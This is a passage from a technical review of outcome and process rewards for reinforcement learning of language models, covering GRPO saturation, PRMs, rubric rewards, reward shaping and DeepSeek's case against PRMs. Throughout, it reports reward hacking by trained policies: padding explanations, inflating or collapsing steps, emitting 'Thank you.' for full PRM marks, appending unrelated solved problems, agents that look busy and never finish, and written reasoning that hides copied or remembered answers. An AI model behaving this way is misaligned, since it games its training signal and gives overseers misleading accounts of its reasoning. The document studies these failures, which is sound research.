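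A group with one mistake does give a signal, but that signal doesn't reflect the quality of the correct solutions. If seven of eight responses are correct, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65 and each correct one gets 0.38, whether it contains a careful derivation or a lucky guess.

### A task whose true reasons a program can compute

To measure how a saturated reward affects reasoning, researchers need a reliable score for the reasoning itself. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can compute that score exactly. The task concerns gates, which are lists of rules that decide whether an AI agent may take an action such as sending an email. Each request to take an action has ten features, including the user's role, the level of authentication and whether the message contains personal data. There are only 124,416 possible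 requests, so a program can check them all.

The program finds every minimal sufficient reason for a decision. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, but would not if any feature were removed from the set. For example, suppose a gate blocks unauthenticated users from sending credentials to a public website. The missing authentication, the credentials and the public website would together be a sufficient reason to block the request, and the user's role would be irrelevant.

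The model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. Another program identifies the features that the explanation cites. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the share of such a reason that the explanation covers, taking whichever reason it covers best. The true reward combines them:

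true reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It also subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

Arunkumar and colleagues then built flawed versions of this reward. The outcome-only version checks whether the explanation states the right decision. The sufficiency version checks how far the cited features settle the decision, so adding irrelevant features never lowers the score. In one explanation from late in training, only three of the eight cited features mattered. Its precision of 0.375 and recall of 1 give a true reward of 0.55, but its sufficiency reward was 1.00.

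Before any training, the researchers tested each reward on explanations whose cited features they had chosen. They measured the selection error, the chance that a reward gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. This error was 0.504 for the outcome-only reward, about the same as tossing a coin, and 0.208 for the sufficiency reward.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 150 steps with each reward, in groups of eight. They also scored every response with the exact reward for comparison, but used those scores for training only in the control runs. The model's true reward started at 0.731 on 96 requests from gates it had not trained on.

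| Training reward | True reward after training | Steps without signal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, run 1 | 0.838 | 11 |
| Exact, run 2 | 0.905 | 24 |
| Outcome only | 0.714 | 137 |
| Sufficiency, run 1 | 0.667 | 68 |
| Sufficiency, run 2 | 0.639 | 51 |
| Exact with 15% noise, run 1 | 0.678 | 0 |
| Exact with 15% noise, run 2 | 0.648 | 0 |

Training on the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871 on average. The outcome-only reward reached its maximum almost immediately, and training on it hardly changed the true reward. This is an extreme case of saturation, because the prompt already contains the decision and the model only has to repeat it. A mathematics verifier's reward saturates much later, once the policy can solve the problems.

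The sufficiency reward led to padding. In the first run, the model's score on this reward reached 0.940 on the test requests while its true reward fell to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The explanations became about ten words shorter in both runs, so a length penalty would not have discouraged the padding. The first run ended 0.204 below the average for the exact reward, but only 0.064 of this gap was a decline from the starting point, and the other 0.140 was improvement that the model missed.

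The noisy reward provided a training signal at every step but still made the explanations worse. For each feature, it had a 15% chance of wrongly recording whether the explanation cited it, and these errors affected about 80% of responses. All four runs with a sufficiency or noisy reward ended below the outcome-only run. A bad process reward can therefore do more harm than an outcome reward that no longer provides a training signal.

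Arunkumar and colleagues found that the loss in their original runs was roughly proportional to the selection error multiplied by the share of steps that gave a signal. This helps explain why the outcome-only reward was not the most harmful despite having the worst selection error. Rewards that overrated explanations did more damage than those that underrated them. A reward that used a language model to identify the cited features did well, with a final true reward of 0.865. However, a program still calculated the score from those features, so the result is little evidence about language models that judge reasoning as a whole.

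When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and several training settings, the sufficiency reward did worse than the exact reward in all ten comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the difference was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. Numerical precision, longer training and the number of trainable parameters did not explain the discrepancy. Outcome-only training again produced little signal. With one setup, it ended 0.019 below the exact reward in one run and 0.094 below it in another.

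Even an exact process reward can saturate, because scoring the reasoning postpones saturation only if the reasoning is harder to get right than the answer. The researchers also trained a model on real access rules from public software projects, where the correct reason is usually one or two features. The model already scored 0.759 before training, and the exact reward gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps.

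### Right answers from unsound reasoning

An outcome reward can also strongly favour bad reasoning. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability. The correct probability is 7/22, but a faulty argument arrives at 9/20. Both fractions give 29, so the verifier accepts the faulty argument and training reinforces it.

This example comes from Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They collected 680 solutions to 170 problems from a 4-billion-parameter model that they had trained on final answers alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways in which unsound reasoning had led to correct answers. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics then reviewed the solutions and revised the list:

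| Type | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Dividing by x without checking that it isn't zero |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 |
| Overgeneralisation | 21 | Testing three values of n and declaring a rule for all n |
| Miracle Steps | 21 | Deriving x = −827, then writing the correct x = 73 |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assuming without proof that a triangle is equilateral |
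| Irrelevant errors | 15 | Finding −5 instead of 5 when only the absolute value matters |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A teacher might forgive dividing by x without ruling out zero, and the rest of the derivation may be sound. A Miracle Step is more serious because the answer did not come from the derivation.

Mang and colleagues suspect that the model often remembers such answers from its earlier training. When they made it answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of unsound reasoning. AIME answers range from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one only about 6% of the time. The model clearly had some access to the answers without written reasoning, but the test does not distinguish memory from an ability to guess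 plausible answers.

Larger models made such mistakes too. The researchers chose 32 questions on which every correct answer from their own model had used unsound reasoning. On these questions, annotators found unsound reasoning in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, both released in 2025. Unsound reasoning was unusually likely to reach the right answer on these questions, so these shares are not typical error rates. Some of o4-mini's solutions were so short that the annotators struggled to judge them.

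### Replacing the outcome reward with a marking scheme

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a rubric, a ten-point marking scheme, to discourage unsound solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a separate rubric for each training problem, with criteria such as checking the domain of a variable or justifying the link between two steps. A 4-billion-parameter reward model learned to mark solutions against these rubrics. Its marks were informative but imperfect, and 17.6% of the correct answers with full marks had unsound reasoning.

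The main result uses Verified Pass@1024, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the outcome reward scored 26.7%, and the model trained with the rubric reward scored 62.6%. When only final answers are counted, the scores were about 58% and 84%, so the rubric-trained model found correct answers to more problems and did not just present the same answers more convincingly.

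Gemini wrote the rubrics, provided the marks used to train the reward model, and judged the results, so it might have favoured solutions written to its own criteria. A comparison with human judgements found no sign of this. Gemini accepted the reasoning in 8 of the 152 solutions from the outcome-trained model that people judged unsound, and in 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained model. It was too strict more often than too lenient, rejecting about 17% of the solutions that people considered sound.

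The same check suggests a smaller improvement. People found unsound reasoning in 38% of the outcome-trained model's correct answers and 33% of the rubric-trained model's. The rubric-trained model had more sound solutions in the sample (304 against 251), but nearly the same number of unsound ones. It is much easier to find one sound solution in 1,024 attempts than to reason soundly every time the answer is correct.

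Mang and colleagues also report that Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, according to Gemini. Their count excludes solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric because, they argue, a rubric reward cannot correct flaws that the rubric misses. A policy that had learned to satisfy the rubric without reasoning soundly would produce the kind of solutions they excluded, so the 71% measures only the reduction in flaws that the rubric catches.

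The rubric-trained model wrote longer solutions, which could be a sign of padding. The researchers reply that longer solutions were less likely to pass Gemini's check, with a correlation of −0.24. This is weak evidence, because hard problems tend to produce both long solutions and mistakes. A better test would be to add redundant steps to finished solutions and check whether their marks rose.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from scoring the process. A rubric written by a stronger model contains information about how to solve the problem, while the outcome reward contains only the answer. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the rubric's value from the ability of the model that wrote it.

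### Shortcuts that the written reasoning hides

A reader can see where the argument breaks in a Miracle Step. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, studied shortcuts that are harder to detect in the written reasoning. They disguised the correct answers to mathematics problems as problem numbers in the prompts and trained models on final answers. The models learned to copy the number and failed when the researchers substituted a wrong one, but their reasoning often looked like an ordinary attempt at the problem. A larger language model that read the reasoning missed many of these cases.

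The researchers detected the shortcut more reliably by cutting the reasoning off early and forcing the model to answer. A model that copies the number can answer correctly almost from the start, while one that needs its reasoning usually can't until near the end. The researchers planted the shortcut, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training data contains one. It does show a limit of process rewards, because a scorer that reads only the written reasoning may reward a convincing derivation that the model didn't use to produce its answer.

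### Checking the steps of a data analysis

In data analysis, the scorer can check more than the text because it can run code. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces DataPRM, a 4-billion-parameter process reward model that inspects files and runs its own tests before scoring a step.

In the DataPRM paper, process reward models (PRMs) designed for general reasoning made two kinds of mistakes. Some accepted silent errors, where code runs normally but does the wrong thing. In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a risk zone around proposed roads, and the PRM marked the step as correct although the zone was missing from the map. Others penalized useful exploration, such as guessing a column name, getting an error message and then looking up the right one. DataPRM therefore gives 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for an error the agent can recover from and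 0 for one it can't.

On DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, using DataPRM to choose among 16 attempts at each task gave 40.9% accuracy. Taking the most common answer gave 38.0%, and using a 72-billion-parameter process reward model for mathematics gave 29.1%. The mathematics model did worse with 16 attempts than with eight, perhaps because the larger set contained more wrong solutions that it scored too highly.

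Qiu and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with GRPO, either on outcomes alone or on this total reward:

total reward = 0.5 × outcome reward + 0.5 × average step score

The outcome reward replaced DataPRM's score for the last step whenever the two disagreed. In a five-step analysis, the outcome therefore determined 60% of the total.

With the outcome reward alone, the policy's entropy (how unpredictable its next token is) fell to about 0.12 after 200 training steps, and the reward stopped rising. With step scores, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept rising. The agent trained with step scores also did better on two other benchmarks, reaching 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench.

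Low entropy and saturation can reinforce each other. As a policy becomes more predictable, responses in a group become more alike and more often receive the same reward. The effect is stronger in small groups, and Qiu and colleagues used groups of four. At 90% accuracy, all four responses are correct 66% of the time. However, higher entropy is not good in itself, since a noisy reward could also keep a policy from settling on one approach. The better benchmark results are stronger evidence that the step scores helped.

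### Getting more from outcome rewards

Developers can reduce saturation without scoring the reasoning. In 2025, Yu and colleagues introduced dynamic sampling as part of a training system called DAPO. It discards groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Every group in the batch then provides a training signal, but the policy must generate more responses as its accuracy rises. If it solves each problem 90% of the time, it must generate about 1.8 groups of eight responses for every usable group. At 99%, it must generate about 13 groups, or 104 responses.

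Dynamic sampling would not have solved the problem with the access gates. It would have collected more groups in which some responses stated the wrong decision, but the reward would still not have depended on the reasons. PAPO, described in a later section, instead compares the reasoning of the correct responses within a group.

Another option is to train on harder problems, which may reduce saturation. If the policy succeeds on half of its attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight give no signal. But on harder problems, a larger share of correct answers may have unsound reasoning, which the outcome reward would reinforce. In the human checks by Mang and colleagues, which covered both of their trained models, 14% of correct answers on MATH-500 had unsound reasoning, compared with 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC, another school competition, and 53% on OlympiadBench.

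Another reply is that GRPO already scores steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that when several responses share an opening, GRPO in effect scores that opening by their average reward. The proof assumes a common version of GRPO with one update per batch.

In a group of six attempts at the price problem, four begin with "80 × 1.25 = 100", and three of these reach the correct answer. The other two begin by claiming that the changes cancel, and both reach a wrong answer. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The correct opening has an average reward of 0.75, so its average advantage is (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5. The false opening has an average reward of 0 and an advantage of −1. GRPO therefore discourages the false step even though the verifier checks only the final price.

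This implicit score estimates the chance of eventual success, much as a PRM does when its labels come from sampled continuations, so it fixes neither weakness of outcome rewards. If all the answers are correct, every opening has the same average reward and every advantage is zero. If a false step often leads to the right answer, GRPO reinforces it.

Sullivan and Koller found shared openings in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses. A single shared word at the start is enough to count, so this figure may overstate how rich the implicit signal is. Openings that many responses share also have a large effect on the update, so a few failures can discourage the opening of a very good solution. They correct for this by dividing each token's contribution by the number of responses that share the same text up to that point. The corrected method did better than ordinary GRPO in 15 of 20 benchmark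 comparisons with small models.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* defends outcome rewards more directly. It reports that training on final answers improves performance even when an attempt counts as successful only if the answer is right and another language model accepts the reasoning. It argues that a model with enough knowledge and logical ability from its earlier training will learn to reason better because good reasoning more often leads to the right answer.

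Rewarding only final answers favours sound reasoning only if it reaches the correct answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Suppose half of a policy's attempts at a problem use sound reasoning and are correct 90% of the time, while the rest are unsound and correct 30% of the time. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.6. Sound attempts score 0.3 above this on average and unsound ones 0.3 below, so training favours sound reasoning. But if the policy remembers the answer and gives it 95% of the time after invented working, those attempts score higher on average than sound ones, and training favours them instead.

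## Training with process scores added to the reward

The most direct way to favour sound reasoning over remembered answers is to add a score for the reasoning to the outcome reward:

total reward = outcome reward + w × process score

The weight w sets how much the reasoning counts. Suppose a PRM gives sound working 0.9 and invented working 0.3. In the last example, sound working led to the right answer 90% of the time and invented working 95%. With w = 0.2, sound attempts average 0.90 + 0.18 = 1.08 and invented ones 0.95 + 0.06 = 1.01, so training now favours sound reasoning. Any weight above about 0.08 would have this effect.

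An additive reward can also distinguish between responses that all have the right answer, and it gives some credit for good steps in a solution that fails. But the policy can increase its total reward by raising the process score alone. How easily it can do this depends on how training combines the step scores.

### Why a sum pays for more steps

When step scores are positive, every extra step raises their sum, even if it is only padding. This rewards the model for splitting or padding its solutions, a behavior called step inflation.

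The two solutions to the price problem show the effect. Suppose the plain correct solution has two steps that score 0.9 each, and the fluent wrong one has four that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. Padding brings each solution to six steps, and every added step scores 0.9. A correct answer is worth 1 point and w is 0.5. The total rewards are:

| Process score | Correct, 2 steps | Correct, 6 steps | Wrong, 4 steps | Wrong, 6 steps |
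|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.90 | 3.70 | 1.45 | 2.35 |
| Minimum | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sum, clipped at 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Successive differences | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Deviations from the solution's mean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under the sum, each padding step adds 0.45 points. With two of them, the wrong solution scores higher than the short correct one, and three add more than a correct answer does. The other rows show proposed remedies, each of which removes the gain from padding in this example.

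Whether the reward encourages more steps or fewer depends on where zero falls on the PRM's scale. If the PRM gave every step 1 point less, a step that now scores 0.9 would reduce the policy's reward by 0.05 points after weighting, and a response with no steps would get the highest process score.

### Repeated steps, clipping and differences

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, documented step inflation in an early trial. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems and gave it 5 points for a correct answer plus the process reward model's score for every step. Six steps scoring 0.9 each therefore earned 5.4 points, more than the 5 points for a correct answer.

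The policy learned to write long series of short, useless steps. In one response to a problem asking for the tenth term of a sequence, early steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve" scored above 0.9. Later steps were a single word or symbol, but even those scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and the response earned 146.42 points in total.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was clipping. It subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. Good steps then receive zero and weak steps receive a negative score, so padding a response cannot raise its total. However, a response that doesn't attempt the problem also avoids any penalty, so only the outcome reward encourages the policy to try.

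The other remedy, called delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the outcome reward. For the fluent wrong solution, the step rewards are 0, 0.7, 0.2 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the first step's score, because the later scores cancel. The rewards from any later step onward also add up to that step's score, except at the last step. Training therefore credits each step before the last with its own score and the final outcome, however many steps follow.

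The model then can't accumulate reward by padding, but padding can still be the safer choice at a given point. For example, a restatement might score 0.9 when the next real step would score only 0.6.

| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers + summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers + clipped scores | 30.3% |
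| Correct answers + differences | 30.7% |
| Correct answers + both remedies | 31.4% |

The 11.2% is from the first of five passes through the training data, because performance got worse in later passes. Normalising the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, only delayed the decline. Accuracy fell from 29.7% on the second pass to 12.4% by the fifth.

The two remedies prevented the damage but improved accuracy only slightly over rewarding correct answers alone. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using both remedies raised MATH accuracy over that baseline by an average of 0.4 points when the models always chose the most probable next token, and by 1.2 points when they sampled their answers.

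### Crediting only the worst step

Researchers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often judge each solution by its worst step, but reinforcement learning normally adds rewards up. To remove this mismatch, Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, uses the lowest step score in training too. The worst step and every step before it receive that score, and later steps receive nothing. In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores and leaves the rest of the training code unchanged.

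In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with a process reward model (PRM) based on the human labels in PRM800K. Summing the PRM's scores made training collapse at step 25, even when the reward also included a term for correct answers. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Using the minimum score instead kept training stable for more than 200 steps. The best checkpoints averaged 49.3% with the PRM alone, 48.3% with a verifier alone, and 53.3% with the PRM plus a verifier on a tenth of the problems. On one benchmark, the runs with a PRM reached the verifier-only run's accuracy in about 30% as many training steps.

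The combined reward's 53.3% average depends heavily on AMC 2023, a set of only 40 problems, on which it scored 82.5% and the other two rewards scored 60%. Without AMC 2023, the averages are 46.0% for the combined reward, 45.4% for the PRM and 45.3% for the verifier. The combined reward also came first with two other base models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points over the next best reward, so its advantage is probably real but smaller than the 53.3% average suggests.

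Cheng and colleagues describe three patterns of reward hacking. In one, training summed the step scores, and the policy learned to plan solutions without carrying them out, because planning steps scored well while attempts to solve the problem risked an error. In another, training subtracted an average step score once for every step. This penalised responses with many steps, so the policy put its whole solution into one step, leaving the process reward model no separate steps to check.

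The minimum does not prevent the last pattern, in which the policy writes "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. This resembles the single sentence that earned full reward from the Qwen PRM in Tiwari and colleagues' experiments. A left-to-right PRM scores a harmless opening using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect that nothing follows. With the PRM as the only reward, every run eventually collapsed this way, and the run that Cheng and colleagues describe did so at step 270. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented the collapse.

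A reward that combines process scores with a check of the final answer can still fail. In a run with doubled process rewards, the policy began to produce long, highly repetitive responses that ended in correct answers. The verifier accepted them, and the process reward model (PRM) did not penalise the repetition because its training data contained no similar examples. Training collapsed within five steps. Removing the answer reward from responses flagged as repetitive hardly helped, because the policy began to repeat itself in ways that the check missed.

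### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping, an older technique from reinforcement learning, gives a stronger guarantee. It assigns a number called a potential to the problem together with the steps written so far, and rewards each step with the change in that number:

step reward = potential after the step − potential before it

Suppose the potential is 0.5 for the bare problem, 0.9 after a good first step, 0.3 after an error, and 0 at the end. Each step earns the change in potential, so the three steps earn 0.4, −0.6 and −0.3, which add up to −0.5. If the potential at the end is always 0, the process rewards add up to −0.5 for every solution to this problem, however many steps it takes. Shaping therefore gives the policy earlier feedback without changing which solutions earn the most.

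The delta method comes close to this, but its total equals the score of the first step, which the policy can raise by writing a better-looking opening.

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two shaping methods to PRMs. The simpler one, a form of generalised reward matching (GRM), subtracts a solution's mean step score from each of its step scores, so the solution's process rewards always add up to zero. The other, ADOPS, compares solutions and corrects the process reward where it would otherwise change which solutions rank highest.

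They tested these methods on about 84,000 stored responses to 5,750 prompts. Each step had a label of 1 or −1, and 52.2% of the responses were correct. For each prompt, they checked which responses had the highest total reward:

| Process reward | Wrong, but highest total | Correct, but below the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Original sum | 3.2% | 44.8% |
| Delta | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| GRM | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% |

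All percentages are shares of the full set of responses. The 44.8% is less alarming than it looks, because a correct response can rank below another correct response that has more approved steps. The 3.2% is the clearer sign of reward hacking, and delta made that figure worse.

The zeros for GRM follow from its definition. If the process rewards of every solution add up to zero, the total reward equals the outcome reward. Forbes and colleagues did not train a policy, so the test doesn't show whether either method helps a model learn.

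The guarantee also has a drawback. Under both methods, all correct responses to a prompt tied for the highest total reward, so a lucky guess scored as high as a careful derivation. Shaping may help a policy find correct answers sooner, but it cannot train the policy to use sound reasoning rather than unsound reasoning that reaches the same answer, which was the main reason for adding a process score.

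### Averages and overall verdicts

Padding can also raise an average of step scores by diluting the effect of a bad step. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, observed this with generative PRMs, which are language models that write a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards gave 60% of the weight to the verdict and 40% to the share of steps judged correct. As training continued, the policy broke simple arithmetic into many small steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 steps at training step 270.

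The reward gained by adding correct steps can be very small. If one step is wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 94.7% to 97.4%, which adds about 0.011 to the total reward. Under GRPO, even a difference this small can produce a full-sized update.

Another reward divided each step's mark by the number of steps, so a single approved step earned 1, while each of ten approved steps earned 0.1. The policy learned to put its entire solution into one step, as Cheng and colleagues had also found with a different formula.

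Using only the overall verdict removed the incentive to change the number of steps but created another loophole. The policy attempted the given problem, then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM scored the appended solution and awarded full marks, while accuracy on the benchmarks fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

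Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks when trained with that rule and the verdict of a PRM that explained its judgements, compared with 43.9% when a verifier checked its answers against the correct ones. Rahman and colleagues compared four rewards using this PRM, and the one with the share of correct steps did worst.

Using the step judgements as a filter worked best. A solution's positive advantage was applied only to steps judged correct, and a negative advantage only to steps judged wrong. This raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 41.1% with the verdict alone to 44.0%. The 2.9-point gain is modest, since one more solved problem on either of the two 30-problem benchmarks adds 1.1 points to the average. Without a penalty on the number of steps, the filter led to step inflation, because the PRM missed more errors in long solutions.

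### Agents that don't finish

Process scores can also distort the work of agents, which act over many turns by calling tools. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The tasks were to select shots, put them in order, trim them, and finish a rough cut with sound and transitions. One language model scored every turn for the process reward. Automatic checks and a different language model scored the finished work for the outcome reward.

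The researchers normalised both rewards and added them with a process weight of 0.5. They either kept the weight fixed or reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50:

| | Before training | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Decayed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Score for finishing a rough cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Tool calls per run | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
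| Runs cut off by a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the agent kept gathering evidence and often ran out of its allowance before delivering anything. After update 30, the process reward continued to rise while the outcome reward fell. The shot-selection score fell from 0.657 before training to 0.482, about what an agent would get by selecting every shot (0.478).

This result probably arose because the judge gave higher scores to turns that looked diligent, such as those that inspected more frames, than to turns that completed the work. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that the policy overused behaviors that had helped it early in training. Simple step inflation doesn't explain the result, because the researchers compared each turn's process score with scores for the same turn in other attempts at the task, so an extra turn added no reward on average.

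Reducing the weight to zero repaired most of the damage. The rate of unfinished runs was still about 20 times the rate with the outcome reward alone, but the overall score was the highest of all. Most of the improvement over the outcome reward came from finishing rough cuts, the longest task. Before training, the judge rated 17% of turns on this task as good and 36% as bad, a more even mix than on the other tasks. An outcome reward reinforces or discourages all turns in a run together, so scores for each turn added more information on this task.

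The schedule may be hard to transfer to other projects. Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, and another task or judge might need the reduction at a different point.

### Additive rewards that improved accuracy

The failures above mostly involve scores that a policy can raise by changing the number of steps or by looking busy. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, use process scores that depend less on either. They study abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence, as in a diagnosis or a detective story. Their reward is a plain average:

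total reward = (correctness + coverage + direction) / 3

The correctness score is 1 or 0. For coverage, a language model lists the relevant details in the prompt and calculates the share that the reasoning addresses. The prompt determines the number of details, so once the reasoning has addressed them all, further steps don't raise the coverage score. The direction score is 1 if the reasoning moves from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works backwards, and 0.5 if it does both.

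Salimi and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 11 tasks not used in training. Each model scored higher on every task than when trained on correctness alone, by 2.7 points on average. The test scores depend only on final answers, so a more pleasing style of reasoning cannot explain the gains.

The two process scores worked much better together than separately. For two of the models, adding either score to the correctness reward improved average accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points, while adding both improved it by 2.2 and 3.5 points. A much larger language model supplied the scores, and its judgement may have contributed to the gains in the same way as the rubrics that Gemini wrote for Mang and colleagues.

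There is less evidence that the reasoning itself improved. Coverage rose from 33.1% to 52.9% in one model, but Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that the result is partly circular, because a language model judged the reasoning in both training and evaluation. Rewording the reasoning and scoring it again would show how much of the increase comes from style. The formula also gives 0.67 to a wrong answer with perfect process scores and only 0.33 to a right answer with process scores of zero. This could not happen if process scores counted only when the answer was correct. A more general objection is that any reward for written reasoning can teach a model to write what scores well, which makes the text a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

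Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, add the two signals at the level of individual tokens. They cut each response at up to five points where the model was most uncertain about its next token, because such points often mark a turn in the argument. A PRM scores each segment between 0 and 1, and every token in the segment receives the same advantage:

advantage = (segment score − 0.5) / 0.289 + (outcome reward − group mean)

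The constants are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A response can have at most six segments and training doesn't add their scores together, so splitting the reasoning into more steps gains nothing.

The formula can still reinforce parts of a wrong solution. Suppose half the responses in a group are correct, with an outcome reward of 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. A segment with a score of 0.9 has a process term of 1.38, so its advantage is 0.38 even in a wrong response. If each step of the fluent wrong solution were a segment, training would reinforce three of its four steps and strongly discourage the false one. This seems reasonable if the three steps are useful, but less so if they only sound careful.

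On 500 problems from MATH, PRPO raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 61.2% with GRPO to 64.4%. Adding the average process score to the outcome reward gave 64.0%, and Ding and colleagues' version of PURE gave 64.2%. PRPO's lead amounts to two problems over the first alternative and one over the second, so most of the gain over GRPO came from using process scores, not from the way PRPO combines them.

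The outcome reward was still necessary, because a 7-billion-parameter model trained on process scores alone wrote shorter and shorter responses and eventually produced meaningless strings. The same problem may arise late in training, because if every response in a group is correct, the outcome term is zero and only the process term remains.

### DeepSeek's case against PRMs

DeepSeek, which introduced GRPO, decided against PRMs for its reasoning model R1. Its 2025 report lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes further resources and complicates the process. DeepSeek accepted that PRMs help rank finished answers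 and guide searches, but found their benefits in training too limited to justify the computation.

Later work supports the concern about defining steps. When Ding and colleagues divided responses at random points instead of points of high uncertainty, accuracy fell from 64.4% to 2.4%. Dividing them into equal parts gave 29.8%. They suggest that a badly placed segment mixes right and wrong reasoning, so any score for it either reinforces the wrong reasoning or discourages the right reasoning.

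Labelling steps now looks more manageable. Rahman and colleagues had a language model check each solution 16 times, without correct answers or human labels, and took the majority judgement on each step. On 788 steps they marked themselves, the majority judgements agreed with theirs 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

The evidence on reward hacking is mixed. Every run that Cheng and colleagues trained on a PRM alone eventually collapsed, which fits DeepSeek's prediction. But in Rahman and colleagues' experiments, PRM verdicts gave better results than a verifier once format rules had closed a loophole. DeepSeek's "inevitably" is therefore too strong for a training run of limited length, though a longer run might have exposed another loophole.

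Whether a PRM is worth the extra computation depends on the setup. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, it increased the time per training step from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds. If a PRM also cuts the number of steps by 70%, as Cheng and colleagues report, total training time would fall by almost half. If it improves accuracy by only a fraction of a point, as in many of the comparisons by Gao and colleagues, DeepSeek's decision is easier to defend.

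## Adding and multiplying rewards compared

Many of the failures in the previous section came from the additive formula, which rewards a good process score even when the answer is wrong. Multiplying the process score by correctness gives a wrong answer no reward, however well its reasoning scores. Multiplication has its own weaknesses, most of which follow from simple algebra.

### When a wrong answer beats a right one

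Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be a learned score between 0 and 1, such as a PRM's score for the reasoning. The two rewards are:

sum: c + λp

product: c × p

Under the sum, a wrong answer scores higher than a right one when its p is higher by more than 1/λ. Suppose the fluent wrong solution to the price problem has p = 0.9 and the plain correct one has p = 0.3. With λ = 2, the wrong solution scores 1.8 and the correct one 1.6. Under the product, the wrong solution scores 0 and the correct one 0.3.

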